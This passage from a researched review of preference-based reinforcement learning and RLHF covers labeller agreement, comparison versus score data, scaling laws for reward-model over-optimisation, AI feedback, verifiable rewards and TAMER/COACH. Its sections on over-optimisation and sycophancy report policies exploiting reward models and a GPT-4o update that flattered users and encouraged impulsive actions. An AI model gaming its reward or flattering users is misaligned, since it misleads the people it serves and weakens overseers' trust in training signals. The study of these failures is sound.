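| Stiennon and colleagues | two researchers who had discussed the pairs | about 95% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
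| Ouyang and colleagues | labellers hired only for testing | 77.3% |
| Bansal and colleagues | one annotator and the majority of three others | 62.7% |

Disagreement can come from mistakes or from different tastes, and the summarisation data allow a rough test. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person independently misses it equally often. If two people agree on 72% of pairs, each is wrong about 17% of the time. The majority of three labellers would then be wrong 8% of the time and would agree with a researcher on 78% of pairs, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues measured. The calculation is crude because pairs differ in difficulty, but it suggests that much of the disagreement about summaries was random error, which extra labels can reduce.

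Questions about values may be different. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite survey research in which people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked months apart. Many of them had no opinion but answered anyway. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would mostly have cancelled out, so the inconsistent annotators must have leaned in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

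### Comparisons and scores

Bansal and colleagues had people score responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs. The scores and the comparisons disagreed for 58% of pairs. This figure overstates the conflict, because it includes pairs in which only one method produced a tie. About 80% of responses scored 5, 6 or 7, so ties between scores must have been common. But some disagreements were real. Annotators sometimes gave the denser response a higher score and then chose the more accurate one when they saw both together.

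A second experiment supported comparisons less clearly. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons from GPT-3.5 and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of several responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model's picks beat the original language model by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained model's picks beat it by 5.3. When people judged by score, the margins were 4 and 5 points, respectively. Training on comparisons therefore had a clear advantage only when people also judged the results by comparison.

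Comparisons also leave out how much a difference matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting a spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both corrections about the same value. A language model that fixes two spelling mistakes then looks better than one that fixes the medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best language model from comparisons alone, even if they all reflect one person's consistent preferences.

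In one study, labellers said how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. They reported that this took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons, though it had the advantage of training on the quantity it had to predict. The method keeps the ease of judging two responses side by side and also measures how much better the labeller considers one of them.

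### Over-optimisation

When a policy trains too long on a reward model's scores, the scores can keep rising while the policy's behaviour gets worse, as in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments. This is called *over-optimisation*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops in language models.

Because human labels would have cost too much, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judge with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. They compared each policy's score from its smaller reward model (the *proxy* score) with its score from the large model (the *gold* score).

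Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The proxy score, by contrast, kept rising roughly in proportion to d. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the curve looks like this:

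| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

By the last row, the policy is no better than before training. Gao and colleagues found a similar curve, d · (α − βd), for *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. They fitted this formula to results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

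They suggest two main causes. The first is random noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus noise, the highest-scoring responses owe part of their score to luck. This makes the gains smaller than the proxy score indicates, but it cannot turn them into losses. The decline probably comes from the second cause, responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

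Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, as stopping training early would have, but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

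Their formula also shows why fresh comparisons help. Suppose training covers a distance of 8 in four rounds of 2, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, each round gains 1.45, for a total of 5.8, compared with 1.35 when one reward model is used for the full distance. Real gains would probably be smaller, since nobody has shown that these assumptions hold over many rounds.

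DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of comparisons, M, to the formula. They prove, in a simplified model, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

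√(min(ln M, K))

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Allowing more divergence is useless without more comparisons, and more comparisons help very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, this curve fitted the best gold scores well. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

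Both studies used a model as the judge and defined its answers as correct. The measured losses therefore come only from the reward model's failure to reproduce those answers, and any errors by a human judge would add to these losses.

### Do judges reward flattery?

One suspected error in human comparisons is a preference for *sycophancy*, or responses that tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but the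 effect was modest, since no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful responses also had an advantage.

They also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response still won 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false response as the most convincing of 4,096.

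Human judges also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These judges were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show that people can fail to recognise a well-written falsehood, which is a different problem from enjoying flattery.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement should count as sycophancy only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. In Bai and colleagues' data, judges preferred the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The agreement was often deserved, and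 in Bai and colleagues' data the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid moral ones. For invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, however, it was 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's judges slightly preferred the less agreeable response. How much judges reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to do.

A small bias in the data could still become a large one in the policy, because training searches for whatever scores highest. The evidence for this is incomplete. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier work as mostly observational and unable to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but some sycophancy was present before that training began.

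The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blames a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

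A thumbs-up rates one response, so the case does not show that comparisons caused the problem, though comparisons did not reveal it either. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage. It did not publish an experiment that isolates the thumbs-up reward, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

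### Comparisons made by an AI

Human labels are also expensive. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. One way to save money is to let a language model do the comparing. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic did this for harmlessness:

1. A language model receives a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle asks which response is less harmful and more like what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.
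2. The model answers A or B, and the program records the probability it gives to each.
3. A reward model learns from these probabilities, together with human comparisons for helpfulness.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's scores in the usual way.

Labels that record probabilities avoid the infinite score gaps that one-sided labels produce. If a label gives A an 80% chance of being preferred to B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln 4, or about 1.4. Anthropic's researchers found that probabilities worked much better than recording only the winner. When they let the judging model reason before answering, its probabilities were always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%.

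Workers rated the resulting models as much less harmful than models trained on human comparisons for both goals. Policies trained for too long still over-optimised, becoming overly harsh or adding stock reassurances to most of their answers to harmful prompts.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls AI feedback a major trend and reports that, in initial studies, it did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks. On 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), different language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. But models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove them right. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's scores contradicted its own comparisons for 59.4% of pairs, about as often as people's did. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, AI judges matched human-verified labels more closely when people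 guided them with similar labelled examples.

### Scoring against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good response. A language model marks each response against the list, and the total is the reward. A rubric for a question about a medicine might give 4 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about side effects and 1 for plain language. A response with the right dose in plain language but no warning would get 5 out of 8.

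This makes it clear what the reward is for, which a reward model trained on comparisons does not. But a person or a model again has to choose the points. They have to decide that a missing warning takes off three times as many points as jargon, much as Zhao and colleagues had to decide that a death takes off 60.

Badly chosen criteria can also reintroduce flattery without any human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is small, and when the values were chosen at random instead, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell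 in others.

### Checking the answer

Some tasks need no judge because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code on test cases. Rewards from such checks are called *verifiable rewards*. Using them is a return to ordinary reinforcement learning with numeric rewards, which works here because "correct" is easy to define and nobody has to weigh it against other goals.

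*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason from such rewards alone, without human demonstrations or comparisons. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Rules checked whether each final answer was correct and whether the response used the required format. The algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), then turned each reward r into

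advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and incorrect ones get −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are incorrect, the model learns nothing from the question.

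R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found that policies exploited them during long training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but the checks did not penalize this as long as the final answer was right. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance but produced text that people preferred.

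### Where human comparisons remain

R1 also had to handle requests with no checkable answer, such as writing tasks. For these, DeepSeek used reward models, but the helpfulness comparisons came from its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. These reward models were used only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

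| Model | Task | Source of the judgement | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | helpfulness | people | 135,296 comparisons |
| *Constitutional AI* | harmlessness | a language model with written principles | 182,831 comparisons |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | helpfulness | DeepSeek-V3 | 66,000 pairs |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | harmlessness | "safe" or "unsafe" labels under written guidelines | 106,000 prompts |
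| *DeepSeek-R1* | mathematics, code and logic | automatic checks | no comparisons |

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is much less specific. The company first trains a model on good responses written by people or other models. It then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its published guidelines and whether users like the responses. OpenAI does not disclose how many human comparisons it uses, for which tasks, or whether its main reward signal comes from them.

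Such gaps make it impossible to say how much human comparison data the industry still uses. Lambert describes collecting preference data as the most opaque part of training, and notes that contracts with suppliers often forbid laboratories to release the data. Very few open models come with both their human comparisons and an account of how the comparisons were collected. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples.

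AI feedback does not remove human comparisons entirely. When Anthropic let its judging model reason before answering, it used a model already trained on human comparisons for helpfulness. People also still compare finished models. Anthropic's researchers used more than 18,000 human comparisons to test theirs, and OpenAI includes side-by-side preferences in its pre-release trials. Lambert writes that Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

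## Why the field stayed small, then grew with language models

Laboratories now collect human comparisons by the hundred thousand, but ten years before they began doing so, only a few university groups studied PbRL. The main groups met at a one-day workshop in Prague on 23 September 2013, held as part of ECML/PKDD, a European machine learning conference.

### Darmstadt, Marburg and Paris

Fürnkranz and Wirth worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Hüllermeier, Cheng and Busa-Fekete at the University of Marburg. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag worked in a research team near Paris. Others, such as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli in the United States, also published methods, but the three European groups kept returning to the subject.

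TU Darmstadt's *Reinforcement Learning with Qualitative Feedback* describes a German project to extend reinforcement learning to non-numerical rewards and advice. The project was mainly theoretical, with one case study planned in games and one in medicine. The chess and cancer work fits that plan.

The workshop's page, ECML/PKDD's *Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Feedback* (2013), lists ten papers, an invited talk and a programme committee of twelve. Only three of the papers were about PbRL in the narrow sense, one from each of the three groups. Akrour and his colleagues presented the robot that learned from its judges' signals, Busa-Fekete and his colleagues their method of ranking policies by wins, and Wirth and Fürnkranz the first version of their survey. The rest dealt with related problems, such as inferring rewards from the medical records of diabetes patients. Four of the twelve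 committee members also had papers on the programme.

The organisers complained that researchers were pursuing these extensions of reinforcement learning "in a rather disconnected manner". Many of the extensions had no sound theory, and none had an accepted framework comparable to the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards. The organisers also wanted shared test problems.

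Part of the difficulty was a disagreement over whether to assume a hidden numerical reward. The German and French groups had made opposite choices in 2011. Such a reward imposes a total order, which the organisers considered unnatural for preferences, but they admitted that giving it up had a drawback and recommended neither choice.

In her invited talk *AI, ML, RL, Rewards, Energy, Values* (2013), Sebag used several examples, including Yavalath, a board game that a program had designed by optimising a list of qualities chosen by a person, such as uncertainty about who will win. She proposed that the program should learn the objective instead. She ended with a "call to arms" to apply the same idea to machine learning research, where people still set many things by trial and error. The obstacles she listed included noise and preferences that change over time.

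### The field in 2017

Wirth and colleagues published their full survey in December 2017, with Akrour, who had since moved to Darmstadt, as a co-author. Its summary table lists 15 methods from 21 papers. Eleven learn a utility function, two learn a preference model and two learn a policy directly, so most researchers had accepted the idea of a hidden numerical utility despite the organisers' doubts.

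The table also lists what each method needs before it can start, which largely explains why few outsiders used them. Six methods need to know in advance how actions change the state. Two more need either that knowledge or a simulator that can start from any state. Another five work only with certain kinds of policy, with small, discrete sets of states and actions, or with recorded experience. Only the method that Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann published in 2016 and the deep reward model of 2017 have none of these requirements.

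Most of the practical applications were in robotics and board games:

- A robot arm learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. Its performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates, but Wirth and colleagues could not tell how many preferences this had taken.
- A robot learned to plan movements for 35 household tasks, such as pouring water or carrying a knife near a person. The user repeatedly picked the best of five proposed movements.
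- A chess program learned from annotated games and came close to a very good hand-written evaluation function. It needed 2.12 million preferences, and people had chosen the 15 features it used.

Nearly all the other experiments used textbook problems such as balancing a pole, where 5 to 40 preferences were typically enough. These problems already have rewards, and a program calculated the preferences from them. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it gives outsiders little reason to adopt the algorithm, because ordinary reinforcement learning could have used the rewards directly.

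Some of the survey's open questions date from 2012. No method that learned a utility could produce a set of incomparable best policies. PbRL also could not yet rule out rare disasters, such as a movement that breaks the robot, because every algorithm weighted all preferences equally. Experiments differed so much in their details that even two papers on the same task were usually not comparable, four years after the workshop had asked for benchmarks. Wirth and colleagues also suggested learning a first utility from demonstrations and then refining it with preferences, which is close to the order of steps in the InstructGPT pipeline.

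In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Wirth identifies noise as the biggest problem with human preferences. Because each preference takes a person's effort, he also looks for ways to manage with fewer. He defended the thesis in June 2017, the same month Christiano and colleagues released their paper. They had made each comparison so quick that they could collect more instead.

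### Counting papers and models

Sorting the 21 papers in the survey's table by year gives a rough picture of the early field:

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on PbRL methods | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are small and fall after 2012, but they also depend on which papers the survey includes. The table leaves out theory, surveys and some early versions of the same work, including the 2011 paper on preference-based policy iteration. The figure for 2017 is probably too low, since the survey was first submitted in December 2016.

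Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* counts the *foundation models* reported to use RLHF, based on the documentation of every model in a Stanford database. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The count was zero for models released in 2021, 7 for 2022 and 16 for 2023. The 2023 list includes GPT-4, Llama 2, Claude 2 and Gemini, but not Mistral 7B.

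Stanford HAI warns that developers may use RLHF without reporting it. More importantly, the rise from 7 to 16 models does not show that RLHF became more popular. According to another chapter of the same report, developers released 149 foundation models in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022, so the share that reported RLHF was around a tenth in both years. The rise from 0 to 7 is the clearest change, but it leaves out the research on summaries in 2019 and 2020, which did not lead to a released foundation model.

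One series counts papers and the other counts models, so they can't be joined into a single curve. Citations would be a better common measure, but OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, gives yearly citation counts for only the last ten years, which in 2026 no longer reach back to the workshop. The change of name also makes the field harder to search, since "preference-based reinforcement learning" misses most papers on language models and "RLHF" misses nearly everything before 2017.

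The counts do support a sequence in which work on PbRL peaked early at a low level, deep networks entered the field in 2017, and RLHF appeared in released foundation models in 2022. Any explanation of the revival has to account for the five years between the last two events.

### Why the method began to work

Neural networks removed one obstacle, the need to design features by hand. Wirth and colleagues concluded that existing methods needed either many preferences or well-designed features, and that designing features took expert knowledge, if it was possible at all. Some researchers had used kernels, which let a linear method fit curves, but these took too much computation when a state had many dimensions. A deep network learns its own features, so the 2017 reward model could learn from the pixels of a video game.

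Deep networks explain the progress on Atari better than they explain the field's revival. The 2012 policy iteration algorithm had already used a small neural network to predict preferences, and deep networks made the shortage of human answers worse. If deep networks had been enough to revive the field, roboticists would probably have adopted the method widely soon after 2017.

The evidence for pretraining is stronger. A pretrained language model produces readable text for people to compare from the start, and a copy of it provides the reward model's features. Pretraining therefore helps with both needs that the 2017 survey identified. Some evidence also comes from outside language. PEBBLE's agent, which explored on its own before anyone judged its behavior, needed far fewer comparisons than Christiano's agent, although it also reused its experience more efficiently.

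The size of the pretrained model also matters. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, training on comparisons made small models worse at a range of standard language tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. This would fit with comparisons mostly bringing out abilities that a model already has, since a small model has fewer of them.

A pretrained model was not enough. GPT-2 was pretrained, but when it was trained to summarise, it still learned to copy from the source text. The next project used both a larger model and closer supervision of its labellers. Nobody has separated the two effects, so some of the credit usually given to scale may belong to better labelling.

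Another explanation is that language models brought tasks for which nobody could write a reward. Lambert gives this as the basic reason for collecting preference data. It explains why laboratories wanted comparisons, but it explains less well why they worked, because earlier researchers had such tasks too. For example, there is no obvious formula for a comfortable way to hand someone a bottle. In 2012 Sugiyama and colleagues applied preferences to human dialogue. They derived the preferences from numerical ratings and, according to Wirth and colleagues, improved on both ordinary and inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore had a suitable task ten years before ChatGPT, but they lacked a model that could write good replies.

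Treating a whole response as one action also made the problem easier. The bottle-passing robot had used the same simplification in 2015. Its program described each attempt by the situation and a few settings of the arm, and learned directly which settings people preferred. Wirth and colleagues expected this approach to fail for policies with many parameters, because its statistical model would need too many samples. It became useful for language only once large networks could score a response of several hundred words.

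Treating each response as complete probably made the early systems simpler to build without making them better, and it suits longer conversations less well. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, 2024) tested a method that takes later turns into account. In a simulated lesson between a teacher and a student, this method outperformed the RLHF methods used for comparison.

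### What a thousand demonstrations can do

All these explanations assume that the comparisons accounted for much of the models' improvement. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) challenged this assumption in *LIMA* by training a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples of good responses, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from internet forums and similar sites and wrote the other 250 themselves. They hypothesized that a model learns almost everything in pretraining, so later training mainly teaches it which style to use with users.

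People then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts:

| Opponent | LIMA preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003, trained with RLHF | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Excluding ties, LIMA won 56% of its comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which is impressive for a model trained on 1,000 examples, but only 24% against GPT-4. The often-quoted figure of 43% for GPT-4 counts every case where LIMA did at least as well, and more than half of those were ties.

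None of these opponents started from the same pretrained model as LIMA, so the study can't show what comparisons would have added. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, held the model fixed, and comparisons still made a clear difference after training on about thirteen times as many demonstrations as LIMA had. LIMA's data also reflected some human preferences, because the researchers chose examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, partly by their ratings, which came from the votes of thousands of users.

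Safety was a weak point for LIMA. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten in which the user clearly meant harm. The test was small, but a developer would not want to release a model with those results.

Later work supports part of the hypothesis. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540, because a small set of good ones had worked better than millions of poorer ones. By then, the trained model's responses were often as good as those the annotators wrote. A few good demonstrations were enough to get started, but Meta still thought comparisons were worth paying for, so it moved its annotators over to them and collected more than 1.4 million.

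In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis more directly by varying the number of training examples for several families of models and measuring performance on tasks with right answers, including mathematics and coding. A handful of examples changed the style of the responses, but accuracy kept improving with more examples, roughly following a power law. Human judges who compare two fluent answers may notice the style first, which would make a model such as LIMA look closer to its rivals than it is. The accuracy results are evidence that 1,000 examples are too few for some skills, but they don't show that the additional data must be comparisons.

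In the 2026 experiment with a Qwen model, by contrast, DPO raised the win rate only three percentage points above what supervised training had achieved. How much comparisons add therefore varies greatly with the model and the quality of the demonstrations. They probably account for less of a modern assistant's good behaviour than the fame of RLHF suggests, but more than LIMA's headline results suggest.

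### Why the method became popular

RLHF worked for years before many people used it. It had produced good summaries by 2020, and in 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all described assistants trained with it, none of which the general public had heard of yet.

The few laboratories that kept developing the method in those years did so for non-commercial reasons. OpenAI worked with DeepMind's safety team on the 2017 research. In OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017) presented the work as a step towards safe AI. They argued that a goal written slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour, so it would be better if people did not have to write goals at all. The European researchers also worried about badly chosen rewards, but they had the more modest aim of enabling people without training in machine learning to teach a robot.

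Well-funded researchers persisted with the method before it had a market because they were concerned about safety. Companies without that motive adopted it later, by which time RLHF also made products more pleasant to use.

University groups could afford the 2017 experiments, but they probably lacked the engineering experience with deep reinforcement learning, which was concentrated in a few laboratories. From 2020 onwards, money largely determined who could work on the method at full scale, because hardly any university could train a language model the size of GPT-3 or pay for the thousands of hours of labelling that the summaries took.

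OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and said it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT with small differences in the data. The release is the best explanation for the public's interest, and its timing fits. But it came too late to account for most of the seven models that reported RLHF in 2022, and some of the 2023 models must already have been in development.

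It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 and InstructGPT papers, told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year. He thought the chat format, easy access, and training that made the model more useful had all helped. If RLHF alone had been enough, InstructGPT should have attracted more attention. Competitors could not easily separate these causes either, so copying the whole approach was the safe choice.

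DPO came out in May 2023, too late to play a part in the events of 2022, but it affected who could take part afterwards. Stanford HAI describes the computing needed for RLHF as an obstacle to wider use and DPO as a sign that such training was becoming more accessible. In *Zephyr* (2023), for example, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at the company Hugging Face used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model in a few hours on comparisons made by GPT-4. It scored higher on a test of conversation than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Zephyr is built on Mistral 7B, so its model family would have counted as a "no" in Stanford's list.

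Zephyr's developers saved on labelling as well as on training, and it is hard to say which saving mattered more. In a Google Research study that Stanford HAI summarises, people preferred summaries from a model trained on AI comparisons to those from a supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human comparisons. A small team could now do without both reinforcement learning and human labellers, with little apparent loss on tasks like summarisation.

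The success with language also brought new attention to the older field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses the newer name but covers control and robotics most fully. Two of its four authors, Weng and Hüllermeier, had presented work at the Prague workshop. Akrour also still works on PbRL. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) uses a population of agents to show the judge more varied behaviour, and reports that this makes learning considerably more robust to judges' mistakes, which Wirth considered the most serious problem in 2017.

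## How much of RLHF comes from the earlier research

Some founders of PbRL now write about RLHF, but this does not show that the people who built language models learned the method from them. The two groups could have reached the idea separately or taken it from the same older source.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to PbRL, which they say the French and German groups introduced independently in 2011. Both groups presented their first PbRL papers at that year's ECML/PKDD conference. Hüllermeier co-wrote both the German paper and the account by Kaufmann and colleagues, so he has some personal interest in the claim.

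*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) starts much earlier, with the advice in a French logic textbook of 1662 to weigh a good or an evil by its probability. It then covers Bentham's utilitarianism, decision theory and optimal control. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert describes RLHF as bringing together three areas: the study of preferences, control and reinforcement learning, and deep learning.

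This account is mainly about inherited assumptions. For example, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences under certain conditions, including that the person can compare any two options and that the preferences don't form cycles. In his 2026 lecture, Lambert says that essentially none of the conditions holds in RLHF. The two accounts are compatible because the theorem helps explain why researchers felt entitled to give each response one number, but doesn't establish who first trained an agent that way.

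A third possible starting point is older than PbRL. In this line of research, people reward or punish an agent directly while it acts.

### Cobot, TAMER and COACH

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) let the program start conversations, introduce users to each other and join in word games. Over five months in 2000 it took 63,123 such actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished it 3,171 times. They did this with special commands or, as a weaker signal, by hugging or spanking it.

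Cobot used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that treated users' feedback as rewards. It learned the preferences of users who had clear ones, but its average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues did not think its behaviour had worsened. Users got bored with actions they had once liked, and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that an agent should not treat such signals as ordinary rewards. An ordinary reward leaves the agent to work out the later consequences of an action. An attentive trainer has already considered them, so her signal is a verdict on the action itself. Their method, TAMER, uses the signal as follows:

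1. The trainer signals approval or disapproval while the agent acts.
2. The program learns a function H(s, a) that predicts her signal for action a in state s.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal, without adding up future signals.

The program learns nothing from a step if the trainer gives no signal, because the trainer may have stopped watching. Knox and Stone tested the idea on Tetris in *TAMER* (2008). By its third game, their agent cleared more than 50 lines on average, and learned about ten times faster than the best agents that trained without a person.

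Like a reward model, the function TAMER learns predicts the trainer's judgements and can replace her once she leaves. The resemblance is even closer for language models if a whole response counts as one action. The policy then maximises a predicted human judgement of its next action, as TAMER does, with no later rewards to add.

But TAMER's function gives each action in a state a single value, whereas a trainer may judge the same action differently as the agent improves. Knox and Stone suspected this themselves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested it with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. Participants rated every step from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog crossed the green cells, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every participant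 saw the detour. Its first step received these ratings:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green cells | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, therefore interprets the signal as the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected return if the agent takes the action and then follows its current policy, and V is the expected return if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose crossing the green cells is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always crosses the green cells, but −4 once the dog has learned the best route. TAMER would have to fit both signals with one number. COACH uses each signal to change the policy directly, so praise makes the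 action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

The experiment shows that feedback depends on the current policy, but not that feedback equals the advantage. If a dog already takes the detour, the advantage of taking it again is 0, yet participants punished the dog for doing so.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes the difference as one between policy-independent and policy-dependent feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that TAMER replaces the reward, while COACH only guides the policy's updates.

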